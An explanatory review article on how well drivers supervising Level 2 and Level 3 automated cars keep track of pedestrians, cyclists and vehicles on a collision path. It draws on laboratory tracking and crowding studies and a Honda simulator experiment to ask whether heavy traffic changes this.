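# Do drivers supervising automated vehicles keep track of road users on a collision path, and does heavy traffic change this?

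## What a supervising driver has to keep track of

Several carmakers sell cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while a person in the driver's seat remains responsible for the driving. That person, the supervising driver, has to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. Some of the most dangerous mistakes involve other road users, such as a cyclist whom the cameras miss or a van that pulls out when the software predicted it would wait. To correct such a mistake in time, the driver must already know that the other road user is there and where they are heading. Psychologists and engineers have studied whether drivers do know this, and whether busy streets make it harder. Their answers depend on which road users they count as relevant, how they measure awareness and how they define heavy traffic.

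### Supervising at Level 2, standing by at Level 3

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation under all conditions). At Level 2 the car controls both steering and speed. According to the SAE wording reproduced by the education campaign PAVE (2026), the driver "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. At Level 3 the driver must drive only "when the feature requests". The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, makes the same distinction in *Levels of Automation*, which describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and the Level 3 driver as available to take over on request.

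A Level 3 system has to recognise when it can no longer cope and issue a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control. A Level 2 system may fail to detect a pedestrian and drive on without warning. The driver's only cue to such a silent failure is the street itself, so the driver has to monitor the surroundings for the whole trip while the car does the steering and pedal work. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, link this loss of physical control, together with poor monitoring, to reduced awareness of the surroundings.

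The best-known system of this kind is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving (Lambert, 2026). It is a Level 2 system, and the driver is responsible at all times (TechSpot, 2026). Tesla describes the car as driving on residential and city streets, negotiating intersections and roundabouts, and making left and right turns (*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*). Tesla tells drivers to pay attention to pedestrians and cyclists, and to be especially ready at blind corners and intersections (owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*). It lists situations that may need intervention, including interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists, unprotected turns across fast traffic and merges onto busy roads. In most of these, another road user's path meets the car's.

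Drivers supervising BMW's Motorway Assistant, also Level 2, have a narrower range of road users to watch. The system allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, according to a market overview by S&P Global (2026). A motorway has no crossings and normally no pedestrians, so the road users who matter are mostly vehicles ahead, behind and in the next lane, whereas on a city street they can come from any side.

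Some carmakers are pulling back from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz offered its Drive Pilot in the United States only in California and Nevada and only up to 40 mph, according to WardsAuto, and has turned to an advanced Level 2 system instead. BMW is leaving its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, as Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. The manufacturer is also liable for a Level 3 car while the system is active, which adds to the cost, and S&P Global expects Level 2 systems to spread much faster up to 2030. An experiment in which the car asks for help therefore tests a different task from the one most owners of automated cars have, which is supervising a Level 2 system. The US regulator's investigation of Teslas that ran red lights will examine whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to supervise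 safely, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*.

### When two paths meet

Two road users whose paths cross collide only if they reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. The simplest check is to divide each one's distance from that point by its speed and compare the arrival times. Suppose the ego vehicle, the car the supervising driver sits in, is 40 m from the point and travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h). It arrives after 4 s. A pedestrian 5.6 m from the point, walking at 1.4 m/s, also arrives after 4 s, so the two collide unless one of them changes speed or direction. Another pedestrian, 2.8 m away and walking at the same speed, arrives after 2 s and is 2.8 m past the point when the car gets there.

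The car and the pedestrian both have width, so the comparison needs a margin. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the pedestrian is 0.5 m across, the pedestrian is in the car's way for 2.3 m of the walk, or about 1.6 s. The person who started 5.6 m away is in the way from roughly 3.2 to 4.8 s. The person who started 2.8 m away is clear at about 2.8 s, some 1.2 s before the bumper arrives. Traffic engineers call this gap the post-encroachment time. Each researcher chooses how small it must be for a crossing to count as a conflict, and plenty of drivers would brake for a pedestrian who was going to clear by 1.2 s.

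Drivers do not do this arithmetic, but they can see a cue to the result through the windscreen. If two road users on a collision course hold their speed and heading, each sees the other at a constant bearing. The pedestrian who will be hit appears 8° to the side of the car's heading at the start and still 8° after 2 s, when the car has 20 m to go and the pedestrian 2.8 m. The pedestrian who will get clear starts at 4°, is straight ahead after 2 s and is 8° to the other side after 3 s. Sailors use the same rule to judge whether two ships will collide.

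The rule is awkward to use on a busy street because sideways movement catches the eye more readily than slow growth. A pedestrian on a collision path barely shifts in the driver's view and only grows, from about 0.7° wide at the start to 1.4° after 2 s, while a harmless one moves across the windscreen. The cue also fails when the vehicle or the pedestrian changes speed or turns, which happens most of the time at an intersection.

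### Three ways to decide who matters

To score a driver's awareness, an experimenter needs a list of the road users who mattered in each scene. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, a 2022 simulator experiment set at urban intersections, gives one way to make that list. It counts road users as potential collision partners if their future path will cross the car's, and anyone else in view as a distractor. The list therefore changes with the car's route, even on the same street. When the car is going straight, the list has one pedestrian and two vehicles. When the car is turning left, that pedestrian and one of the vehicles come off the list and two other pedestrians are added. A supervising driver who does not know which way the car is about to turn cannot know who is on the list. The definition also leaves out timing. The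 car in this experiment stopped at the intersection and waited for the others to pass, so a listed road user was a danger only if the car set off too early.

Other researchers rely on annotators, who watch recorded or simulated drives and mark each object they think could influence how the car should drive. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, object that such labels are expensive and rest on the annotator's common sense, which may not match what the automated car needs.

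In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) define an object as relevant if the car would drive differently without it. To apply this definition, they deleted one object at a time from simulated scenes and reran the planning software. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or shifted the planned path by more than 1.5 m on average. Smaller changes could be noise, because the software's output varied a little with the order in which it received the objects.

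Deleting road users one at a time to test their relevance fails when two of them have the same effect. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe a car that waits to turn left while two other cars approach. If either one is removed, the car still has to wait for the other, so both are classed as irrelevant. They therefore start from an empty road, add a single object and measure how far the car's plan for the next 5 s departs from its empty-road plan. In their example, adding a car that was about to turn at the junction shifted the plan by 6.1 m on average. Adding a car that stopped to give way did not shift the plan, so it was classed as irrelevant, although human annotators in an earlier dataset had marked it as relevant under the same conditions.

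Lusvarghi and colleagues count that disagreement against the annotators, but the annotators' judgements suit a supervising driver better. The simulation gave the planner the other car's true movements for the next 10 s. A driver at a real junction has no such forecast and has to watch the other car until it has stopped. A more serious problem for this purpose is that the counterfactual label depends on how the software behaves. If the software fails to respond to a pedestrian, its plan is the same with or without the pedestrian, so the pedestrian is labelled irrelevant in exactly the situation the supervisor is there to catch. Labels based on paths and arrival times avoid this problem because they do not depend on how the car responds.

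### Situation awareness and the freeze-probe test

The usual framework for describing how fully a driver is aware of a pedestrian comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Her definition of situation awareness is among the most popular, according to de Zwart, Jansen and colleagues in *When is more actually better*. It has three levels, which are unrelated to the SAE levels. Level 1 is perception: the driver has noticed a person near the kerb. Level 2 is comprehension: the driver understands that this person is walking towards the lane the car will use. Level 3 is projection: the driver expects the person to be in that lane in about four seconds. A supervising driver needs all three, because a correction has to begin before the paths meet. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) tries to estimate these levels inside a car. It computes Level 1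 from eye-tracking data, as the probability that the driver's gaze paused on each object, and handles Levels 2 and 3 together in another module. However, a driver can look at a road user without noticing them.

The most widely used direct measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a freeze-probe test. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks drivers about the scene. Questions can address any of the three levels, from where the other vehicles were to which of them would have reached the junction first. In the augmented-reality experiment, drivers named all the regions where they believed there were pedestrians or vehicles, which tests only perception. The experimenter can check answers against the simulator's record, which makes the test more trustworthy than self-ratings. De Zwart and colleagues report that self-ratings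 follow people's confidence and do not correlate with objective measures.

The freeze method relies on memory, because drivers answer after the street has disappeared from view, and people can hold only a few objects in mind at once. A driver who saw a parked van, judged it harmless and forgot it gets the same score as one who never saw it. This matters most when comparing light and heavy traffic. A driver who perceives everything but can report only four positions would score 100% with four road users present and 33% with twelve. If the four they remember are the ones on a collision path, the lower score is not a sign of danger. A fair test therefore has to score collision-relevant road users and distractors separately. Repeated freezes are also a problem, because after the first one drivers know what is coming and may start to memorise positions they would otherwise ignore.

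De Zwart and colleagues also warn that a score meant to measure safe driving should leave out questions that have no bearing on safety. Some studies mixed such questions with relevant ones, such as the speed of surrounding traffic. One research team asked about the colour of a pedestrian's coat but analysed those answers separately. Irrelevant questions are still useful in the test because they keep drivers from working out from the questions what they should look for.

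A meta-analysis by Endsley, which de Zwart and colleagues cite, found a mean correlation of 0.459 between SAGAT scores and performance. The scores therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in performance, though this figure pools driving with aviation, military tasks and process control. Endsley describes the link as probabilistic, in that good awareness makes a good decision more likely without guaranteeing it, and a driver with poor awareness may avoid a bad outcome by luck. Researchers can use the scores to compare how much drivers knew in different conditions, but there is no agreed level at which awareness becomes sufficient for safety.

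### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to see danger

A driver who claimed that there was a hazard everywhere would never miss one. To guard against this, researchers borrow two measures from signal detection theory. A hit is a hazard that the driver reports, and a false alarm is a report of a hazard where there is none. Sensitivity, written d′, expresses how well the driver tells the two situations apart:

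d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The criterion, c, expresses how ready the driver is to say "hazard":

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A c of zero means no leaning either way, and a negative c means a leaning towards "hazard".

Suppose a driver reports 80% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 20% of harmless road users. Then d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c is 0. After a change such as a new display or a stern instruction, the same driver reports 90% of hazards but raises false alarms on 40% of harmless road users. Although the hit rate has risen, d′ has fallen to 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53, which means the driver is slightly worse at telling hazards from harmless road users. Meanwhile, c has moved to −0.51, which means the driver is much more willing to call something a hazard.

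That shift may still be sensible, since braking needlessly is usually less harmful than missing a pedestrian. But it adds more false alarms when more harmless road users are in view. With 5 hazards and 95 distractors, the driver's original settings give 4 hits and 19 false alarms on average, and the later ones give 4.5 hits and 38 false alarms. Hit rates alone therefore cannot show whether a driver perceives hazards better or is only more cautious. Freeze-probe tests have the same problem if they credit drivers for each road user they place correctly but don't penalize them for reporting road users who were never there.

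### What counts as dense traffic

Researchers use "density" for at least three quantities. The simplest is the number of road users present, either in the scene or per unit of area or road length. Lusvarghi and colleagues, for instance, simulated between 50 and 400 vehicles per square kilometre. Even 400 per square kilometre, spread evenly, puts only about three vehicles within 50 m of the car. Real vehicles bunch at junctions, so the number near the driver, which is the one that matters to them, can rarely be inferred from a district average.

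Another quantity is the share of the driver's view that road users fill. A bus 2.5 m wide and 3 m high, seen from behind at 10 m, fills about fourteen times as much of the view as ten pedestrians standing side by side 40 m away. But the driver has only one object to keep track of in the case of the bus, compared with ten pedestrians who each have their own path. The bus's main effect is to hide whatever is behind it.

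Traffic flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour, which equals vehicles per kilometre multiplied by their speed. A jam with 100 vehicles per kilometre moving at 10 km/h and an open road with 10 vehicles per kilometre moving at 100 km/h both have a flow of 1,000 vehicles per hour. The driver in the jam has ten times as many vehicles on each kilometre of road but far more time to deal with each one. Two experiments with traffic described as heavy can therefore have put quite different demands on the driver.

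## Laboratory tests of tracking and of seeing in crowded scenes

On a street, the number of road users, their speed, their spacing and their size all change together, which makes it hard to say why a busy scene is difficult. In a laboratory, psychologists can change one of these and hold the rest constant. But the experiments below are less realistic than a street. Participants sat and watched discs, spheres, photographs or short videos, and none of them supervised an automated car.

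### Keeping track of marked targets

Pylyshyn and Storm introduced the standard test, multiple object tracking, in 1988. A participant sees identical objects on a screen, for example eight discs. Half of them flash or gain an outline for about a second to mark them as targets. The marking then disappears, and all eight discs move independently for several seconds. When they stop, the participant points out the targets. The targets look the same as the other discs, called distractors, so the participant can only identify them by following each one the whole time.

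People can track about four identical objects at once, according to Hyönä, Li and Oksama (2019) in *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking*. They compare the task to crossing a busy intersection, where a driver must track approaching vehicles and pedestrians. But road users are not identical, and a driver needs to know that the cyclist is on the left and the van on the right, because they will behave differently. When the objects differ and participants must remember which is where, Hyönä and colleagues put the limit at perhaps two.

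People can track more or fewer than four objects, depending on how fast the objects move. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, review experiments in which participants tracked eight or nine slow objects but only one very fast one. Researchers disagree about why speed matters. Some think a faster object takes more attention to track. Others think fast objects pass close to one another more often, and each close pass is a chance to mistake a distractor for a target. Adding distractors also lowers accuracy. This may be because more objects in the same space means more close passes, or because people use attention to suppress the distractors and have less left for the targets.

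Many road users move across the driver's view more slowly than the objects in these displays. In the previous section's example of two pedestrians, the harmless one moved across the view at about 2° per second at first and about 8° per second later, while the one on a collision path barely shifted. So while the car drives straight at a steady speed, the road users who are hard to follow because they move quickly across the view are mostly harmless.

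Hyönä and colleagues report that, in eye-tracking studies, participants spend much of the time looking at empty space between the targets and follow at least some of them with peripheral vision. When a target is about to disappear behind another object or change direction after a collision, participants quickly look at it. But they do not seem to look ahead to where a target is going. In one set of experiments, their gaze trailed the targets by about a tenth of a second. Those targets were discs that moved rather unpredictably, and a pedestrian crossing a road is usually easier to anticipate.

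### What extra distractors do to attention

Accuracy alone cannot show whether distractors weaken attention to the targets or only cause more mix-ups. Adamian and colleagues therefore recorded brain activity from the scalp while people tracked. They made the targets flicker at one rate and the distractors at another, for example 10 and 12 times per second. The visual parts of the brain respond in step with a flickering object, and the response grows when the person attends to it. The researchers could therefore measure the response to targets and to distractors separately, and combine them into an index of attention:

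index = (response to targets − response to distractors) / (response to targets + response to distractors)

An index of zero means the brain responded equally to both. If heavy demands spread attention more thinly, the index should fall as the display gets harder.

In their first experiment, 22 people followed four targets among eight red discs for four seconds while keeping their eyes on a central point. The researchers left out five people with too few usable trials. The discs moved at 3.8° or 7.6° per second, or at a top speed that the paper gives as both 10.4° and 10.9°. Participants picked out all four targets on 97% of trials at the slow speed, 90% at the medium speed and 82% at the fast one. The index, measured over the middle of the back of the head, was 0.05, 0.03 and 0.07 at the three speeds, with no reliable difference between them. An unplanned later analysis of electrodes further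 to the sides also showed no weakening.

The second experiment kept the speed at 5.7° per second and the number of targets at four, but varied the total number of discs. After each trial, the researchers pointed to two discs in turn and asked whether each was a target. Among the 41 people in the analysis, accuracy fell from 86% with eight discs to 81% with twelve and 77% with sixteen. The index at the side electrodes rose slightly, from 0.11 to 0.17 and then 0.18, so attention to the targets did not weaken. An index of 0.11 means the response to targets was about 25% stronger than the response to distractors, and 0.18 means it was about 44% stronger.

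In an earlier study by the same laboratory, by contrast, each target received less extra attention as the number of targets grew. Adamian and colleagues conclude that people adjust the strength of their attention to what they are trying to do, and that extra speed and extra distractors cause errors by bringing targets and distractors close together more often.

If this carries over to the road, crowded scenes are hard for two reasons. Additional road users on a collision path divide the driver's attention further. Additional harmless road users don't reduce the attention each relevant one gets, but they create more chances to lose track of a relevant one or confuse it with a neighbour. Telling a driver to concentrate harder would do little to prevent such confusions. In this experiment, however, tripling the number of distractors lowered performance by a modest nine percentage points.

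That estimate is uncertain, partly because the researchers could only use brain recordings from trials that participants got right, so the index would not reflect any lapse of attention that caused an error. The discs also looked identical. A driver could easily mix up two pedestrians in a group crossing in both directions, but is unlikely to mix up a pedestrian with a bus, so mixed traffic should produce fewer confusions than the discs did. On the other hand, the discs bounced off each other and never overlapped, whereas a bus can hide a pedestrian completely.

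### When nobody marks the targets

The biggest difference between this task and supervising a car is that nobody marks the targets on the road. In the laboratory, the outlines show participants which targets to follow, and the targets stay the same until the trial ends. A supervising driver has to work out which road users matter, stop tracking those who have cleared the car's path and start tracking new ones, including when the car turns. Someone with excellent tracking ability could follow four pedestrians perfectly and still miss a cyclist who is about to cross, an error that tracking scores don't measure.

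Tracking can be tested without marking targets if every object is relevant. In *Interactive Multiple Object Tracking (iMOT)*, Thornton, Bülthoff and colleagues (2014) asked people to prevent all collisions between identical, randomly moving spheres on an iPad by moving them with a finger. In the version that allows a direct comparison with the standard tracking task, participants could keep an average of 6.6 objects apart but could track only 4.0, with objects moving at 2° per second in both tasks. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the other.

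The gap probably arises because preventing collisions does not require remembering which object is which. A participant can concentrate on the pair that is about to touch and then move on to the next. A driver may likewise be able to cope with more road users than they could list in a freeze-probe test, in which the scene suddenly goes blank. But the participants could push objects apart well before they met, and a supervising driver cannot do this with pedestrians.

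The Multiple Object Avoidance task is closer to driving because the participant controls only one object. In *The Multiple Object Avoidance (MOA) task measures attention for action* (Mackenzie, Vernon and colleagues, 2021), people used a mouse to steer a blue circle away from red circles, which moved in straight lines and bounced off the edges and each other. The task started with three red circles, and another appeared every ten seconds. The score was the time until the blue circle first hit a red one. It averaged about 28 seconds, by which point five red circles were on the screen.

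The researchers compared these scores with performance in a driving simulator. They recruited 42 drivers, with an average age of 23, and 38 completed all the drives. The simulator took points off for errors, including those in steering, speed, giving way and gear changes. Better avoidance scores went with better driving on the urban route (a correlation of 0.50), the suburban route (0.32) and the motorway (0.36). A correlation of 0.50 means that avoidance scores account for a quarter of the variation in driving scores.

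Mackenzie and colleagues then tested whether the task improved predictions based on driving experience and the Useful Field of View test, which measures the shortest display time at which people can identify a central object and locate another among distractors. Adding the avoidance score raised the share of variation explained on the urban route from 18% to 27%, but it did not reliably improve the prediction on the suburban route or the motorway. This would make sense if the task measured an ability that drivers need most in complex traffic, as the team described it in earlier research. With 38 drivers, though, the gap between correlations of 0.50 and 0.36 could easily be due to chance.

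The urban route also contained three pedestrians who walked into the road without looking. Drivers with better avoidance scores looked at these pedestrians sooner once they had stepped off the kerb, with a correlation of −0.41 between score and delay. There was no such relationship while the pedestrians were still walking towards the road, which is when a supervising driver has to anticipate the crossing to correct the car in time. The avoidance score also no longer helped predict looking times once the researchers took experience and the Useful Field of View test into account.

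The task is a weak way to judge individual drivers. When 28 of the participants repeated it six months later, their two scores correlated at only 0.42. Avoidance scores also rose with driving experience, so it is unclear whether people who are good at avoiding become better drivers or whether driving makes people better at the task. Everyone in the study drove manually, and much of what the simulator scored, such as steering and gear changes, is work that automation takes over.

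Standard tracking tests also predict some aspects of manual driving. Mackenzie and colleagues cite studies in which people with poorer tracking scores did worse on road tests and were worse at detecting pedestrians in a simulator. In their own earlier study, avoidance scores predicted simulated driving better than tracking scores did.

### Waiting for a rare failure

Participants in all of these tasks are busy from start to finish, whereas a supervising driver mostly watches a system that behaves correctly. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) uses a tracking display that comes closer to the supervising driver's task. Dots moved along visible lines towards an object in the middle of the screen and normally turned away before reaching it. Occasionally a dot failed to turn, and the participant had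 to press a button before it hit the object. In each block of trials, participants had to monitor only the half of the dots that were one colour.

Half of the relevant dots failed to turn in one condition, and only 6% did in the other. Both conditions had the same number of dots, so any difference came from how often participants had to act. At the start, participants missed 29% of the failures when these were frequent and 40% when they were rare. Over about half an hour, misses fell to about 17% when failures were frequent, but rose to as much as 76% in the final block when they were rare. Reaction times also lengthened in the rare condition.

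The 76% figure is imprecise because each block of the rare condition contained only two failures per person. The upward trend over the whole session is more reliable. It is worrying for supervisors because the display made the task easy. The screen showed the correct path of every dot, and participants could tell from the colour which dots to watch. The 6% failure rate is also high compared with that of a car that handles nearly every pedestrian correctly. The experiment suggests that a driver who can track everyone on a street may still fail to react if nothing has gone wrong for a long time, however dense the traffic is.

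### Judging a collision against a busy background

A driver who has noticed an approaching cyclist still has to judge whether their paths will meet. Lemon and Andersen (2015), in *Collision Detection in Cluttered Driving Scenes*, tested whether a busy background makes the main cue, a constant bearing, harder to use. Eight students watched a computer-generated road as if they were driving along it, while a red sphere approached from about 20° to one side. In half of the 450 trials, the sphere was on course to hit them after 7.2 seconds, and in the rest it would have passed to the left or right. The display stopped after one, three or five seconds, and the students had to say whether the sphere would hit them.

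The students were worse at telling collisions from near misses when the scene contained stationary objects behind the sphere. They recognised fewer collisions, but their false alarms did not change. They did better when they could watch for longer, but the researchers found no sign that the extra time removed the effect of the background. Lemon and Andersen think the driver's own movement causes this effect by making buildings, signs and parked cars sweep across the view. Against this moving background, an object at a constant bearing may look as if its bearing is changing.

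The sample was tiny, and a sphere moving in a straight line at constant speed is very different from a cyclist. Still, the added objects were not traffic, which suggests that density should not be judged by traffic alone. A street lined with parked cars and signs could make a collision harder to foresee even if the cyclist is the only other person on it. The students' errors were also mainly missed collisions rather than false alarms, and a supervising driver who misses a collision lets the car continue when it should brake.

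### Crowding away from the centre of gaze

At any moment, a driver sees only a small part of the street sharply. In peripheral vision, people find it harder to recognise an object when other objects are close to it, an effect known as visual crowding. *Visual crowding in driving* (2020) describes it as a major bottleneck for recognising objects in clutter. As a rule of thumb, crowding begins when the distance between the centres of two objects is less than about half the eccentricity, which is the angle between the object to be recognised and the point where the person is looking.

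For a pedestrian 20° away from the driver's gaze, this means that any object within about 10° of the pedestrian can interfere. If the pedestrian is 20 m ahead, 10° is roughly 4 m on the street, and someone standing next to a parked car is usually well within that distance of it. The rule predicts no crowding when the driver looks directly at the pedestrian, because the eccentricity is then zero. Crowding therefore matters mainly because it makes a pedestrian harder to pick out as someone worth looking at, so the driver may fail to look.

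Researchers established the rule with letters and simple patterns on blank screens, and there was some reason to doubt that it holds in real scenes. People can recognise animals in natural scenes even 70° from the centre of gaze, and the setting helps by narrowing down what an unclear object could be. Ringer, Coy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Investigating Visual Crowding of Objects in Complex Real-World Scenes*, using household objects in realistic computer-generated living rooms. Each target was about 12° from where participants were looking and had four objects around it, 2.5° to 9.8° away. The scene appeared for 80 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move, and participants then chose the target's name from a list of fifteen. They did worse when the surrounding objects were closer, so a familiar setting does not eliminate crowding.

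A 2015 experiment used 24 photographs of streets taken from behind the steering wheel. The researchers edited each one to make versions with and without a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and with and without vehicles near that person. Students saw each picture for a quarter of a second, to the left or right of where they were looking, and said whether it contained a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. This was their only task, so they were expecting to find one.

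Adding vehicles raised the share of people missed from 24% to 42%, while false alarms stayed at 16%. The researchers described this change as a bias, meaning the students needed more evidence before reporting someone. On the usual measures, sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.90 to 1.30 and the criterion (c) rose from 0.19 to 0.43.

However, the students may not have become any more reluctant to report a pedestrian. When hits fall and the false alarm rate stays the same, c automatically rises by half as much as d′ falls. Here that would be a rise of 0.30, and the actual rise was 0.24. The results are therefore what one would expect if the students kept the same standard of evidence and the nearby vehicles made the person harder to see. The same arithmetic applies to the shift in criterion that Lemon and Andersen reported. The students seem to have seen a street with cars and no pedestrian, without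 any feeling that something might be there, and a driver with that impression has no particular reason to look again.

In a second experiment with the same pictures, students missed pedestrians most often, overlooking 65% of them in crowded scenes. Traffic explains only part of this, because students missed 55% of the pedestrians even without vehicles nearby. The researchers had also changed the instructions from looking for people "on or near the road" to looking for people "on the road", which may have led students to pay less attention to the pavement, where many of the pedestrians were. The pedestrians may also have differed from the cyclists and motorcyclists in size, position or contrast, because the researchers did not control for these features.

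Ringer and colleagues question whether crowding in the strict sense caused the misses. The experiment did not measure how far each person was from the centre of gaze or from the nearest vehicle, so nobody can check the results against the half-eccentricity rule. Crowding also normally makes objects hard to identify without making them hard to detect. They suggest that the vehicles may have drawn attention away or masked the person in some other way, but note that the task did involve identification, since students had to recognise a shape as a pedestrian or cyclist. Whatever the mechanism, the practical result is fairly convincing, because the editing kept the person and the street the same, and the person was easier to miss with vehicles nearby.

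Most of the difficulty disappeared when people had time to look. In a further test, a red dot first marked where the person would be, and the picture then stayed on the screen until the student answered. Accuracy was above 96% with and without added vehicles. This is the best case for a driver, because the dot showed students where to look. A driver with unlimited time but no dot would probably perform somewhere in between.

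### Moving scenes and second hazards

Photographs leave out motion, which can reveal a hazard quickly. Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards*, measured how long people need to perceive a hazard in a moving road scene. According to MIT's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, 49 people watched dashcam clips on a large screen and responded with a toy steering wheel and pedals. Older drivers needed more time than younger ones. In the MIT article, Wolfe warns that an automated car designed around young drivers' reaction times would be unsafe for older drivers. Nearly all the participants in the tracking, crowding and photograph experiments were students or other young adults, so their results probably overstate how well the average owner of an automated car would do.

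The students in the photograph experiment never had more than one person to find, but a busy junction can contain two hazards at once. In other search tasks, people who have found one target often overlook another in the same display. Sall and Feng tested whether this also happens in driving. *When you spot one driving hazard you may be missing another* (Shipman, 2019) describes their three studies, in which they asked people to identify safety-related targets in simulated traffic scenes. The article's title suggests that it may. A supervising driver could well notice a hazard that the car is already handling, such as a bus pulling out ahead, and overlook a cyclist whom the car has failed to detect.

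## The simulator experiment on road users whose paths cross the car's

Xiaofeng Gao and four colleagues at the Honda Research Institute USA had 20 people supervise a simulated Level 2 car, and reported the results in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*. Participants in the laboratory tests had no car to supervise. The researchers scored drivers only on road users whose future paths crossed the car's, in light and in dense traffic. Drivers knew where about half of these road users were. Doubling the traffic made no clear difference, but an experiment with 20 people could only have detected a large one.

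### Twenty drivers and a recorded drive

The drivers were 12 men and 8 women aged 20 to 49. All had held a licence for more than two years and drove over 5,000 miles a year. They sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three 55-inch screens. The researchers asked them to keep watching the traffic and to press the brake if they wanted to take over.

The simulator replayed the steering and pedal movements of an expert who had driven the routes beforehand, rather than running self-driving software, so the car behaved the same way for everyone. It also behaved correctly, so the drivers had no real mistake to catch.

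Each participant made two drives of about 15 minutes through a city in daylight, one in light traffic and one in dense traffic. The results come from six intersections in each drive. Each intersection had two or three collision-relevant road users ("targets"), with an average of 2.7. The researchers varied the traffic density by changing only the number of other road users ("distractors"). Intersections had an average of five road users in light traffic, including about 2.3 distractors, and ten in dense traffic, including about 7.3 distractors.

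The design's main strength is that only the number of harmless road users differed between light and dense traffic, whereas on a real street the number of relevant ones usually rises too. Two of the four groups of drivers started with dense traffic, so practice should not favour either density. However, the light and dense routes ran in opposite directions, so the drivers may have seen different buildings and street furniture on each. Any effect of density therefore cannot be separated from an effect of the surroundings, which can matter by themselves, as Lemon and Andersen's experiment with an approaching sphere showed.

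### One intersection, step by step

At one intersection, the car stops at the stop sign and waits to go straight. The targets are a pedestrian crossing on the far side, directly ahead of the driver, and two cars, one passing through the near half of the intersection and the other through the far half. The dense version adds pedestrians and vehicles as distractors.

In some drives, the display then draws boxes around the three targets, red for the pedestrian and blue for the cars. One second later the simulation freezes. The pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights disappear, leaving an empty intersection with several regions marked on it. The driver is asked which regions held a pedestrian just before the freeze and which held a vehicle, with the two questions in random order. For each region, the driver also rates their confidence from 0 to 100.

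The researchers timed the scene so that no distractor shared a region with a target, so drivers could not get credit for noticing a target by remembering a distractor. A driver who named the right region with a confidence above 50 counted as having high awareness of the target. A driver who named it with a confidence of 40 counted as having low awareness, the same as one who had not named it.

Every such intersection had a twin in the same drive, with the same targets on the same paths. At the twin, the simulation froze one second earlier, before any boxes appeared. There was one pair each for going straight, turning left and turning right. At two more intersections, drivers were asked decoy questions, for example about the colour of the traffic light, to make the pattern harder to learn.

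Each drive therefore had eight freezes, all at intersections. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, an overview of 14 systematic reviews, that freeze-probe tests are supposed to stop the task at unpredictable moments. Drivers in this experiment could soon learn to expect questions whenever the car stopped, so their scores may overstate what people know when they aren't expecting questions.

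### About half of the targets

At the later freeze, drivers were correct on 52% of the targets without boxes and 60% of those with boxes. If the boxes had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.14).

The 52% figure matters more for ordinary supervision, because most cars do not draw boxes around pedestrians on the windscreen. It is a low score for people who were sitting in a stationary car and had reason to expect a question. But in some of the misses, participants may have noticed the road user and then forgotten, or been too unsure to say so.

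The same laboratory had found a similar level of awareness in an experiment without automation. Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, analysed answers from 44 people who watched videos of drives and moved the steering wheel and pedals to match. The videos paused at eight intersections, which had 28 targets in total. People were unaware of the target in 55.8% of cases, so they were aware of it in about 44%, compared with 52% in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different scenes and targets, so this difference does not show that automation helps. Gao and colleagues did not test manual driving, so it is unclear whether supervising made their drivers miss more than they would have while driving.

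The paper also gives no scores for distractors, although drivers had to name every occupied region they could remember. This is a serious gap, because without those scores readers can't tell whether drivers were picking out the road users who mattered or remembering the scene without regard to danger. Placing 52% of the targets and 20% of the distractors would mean the former, and placing 52% of both would mean the latter.

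There is also no false-alarm rate for empty regions, so a change in guessing might not show up in the scores. Suppose drivers had wrongly named 10% of the empty regions in light traffic and 25% in dense traffic, while their hit rate fell from 54% to 50%. Sensitivity (d′) would have roughly halved, from 1.38 to 0.67, but the accuracy scores would hardly have changed.

### Comparing one intersection with its twin

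Gao and colleagues also compared each driver's answers at the two intersections in a pair. Without boxes, drivers with high awareness of a target at the early freeze also had high awareness of the matching target at the later freeze in 69.0% of cases in light traffic and 59.5% in dense traffic. With boxes, they did so in 78.6% of cases in light traffic and 66.7% in dense traffic. Among drivers who started with low awareness in light traffic, 36.8% had high awareness at the later freeze without boxes and 55.3% with them. Across all targets, the boxes had no statistically significant effect on these figures at either density.

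The paper describes these drivers as maintaining or improving their awareness. A driver who "maintained" awareness of the far pedestrian had noticed one such pedestrian at one stop and a different one at a later stop, rather than kept watching the same pedestrian for one more second.

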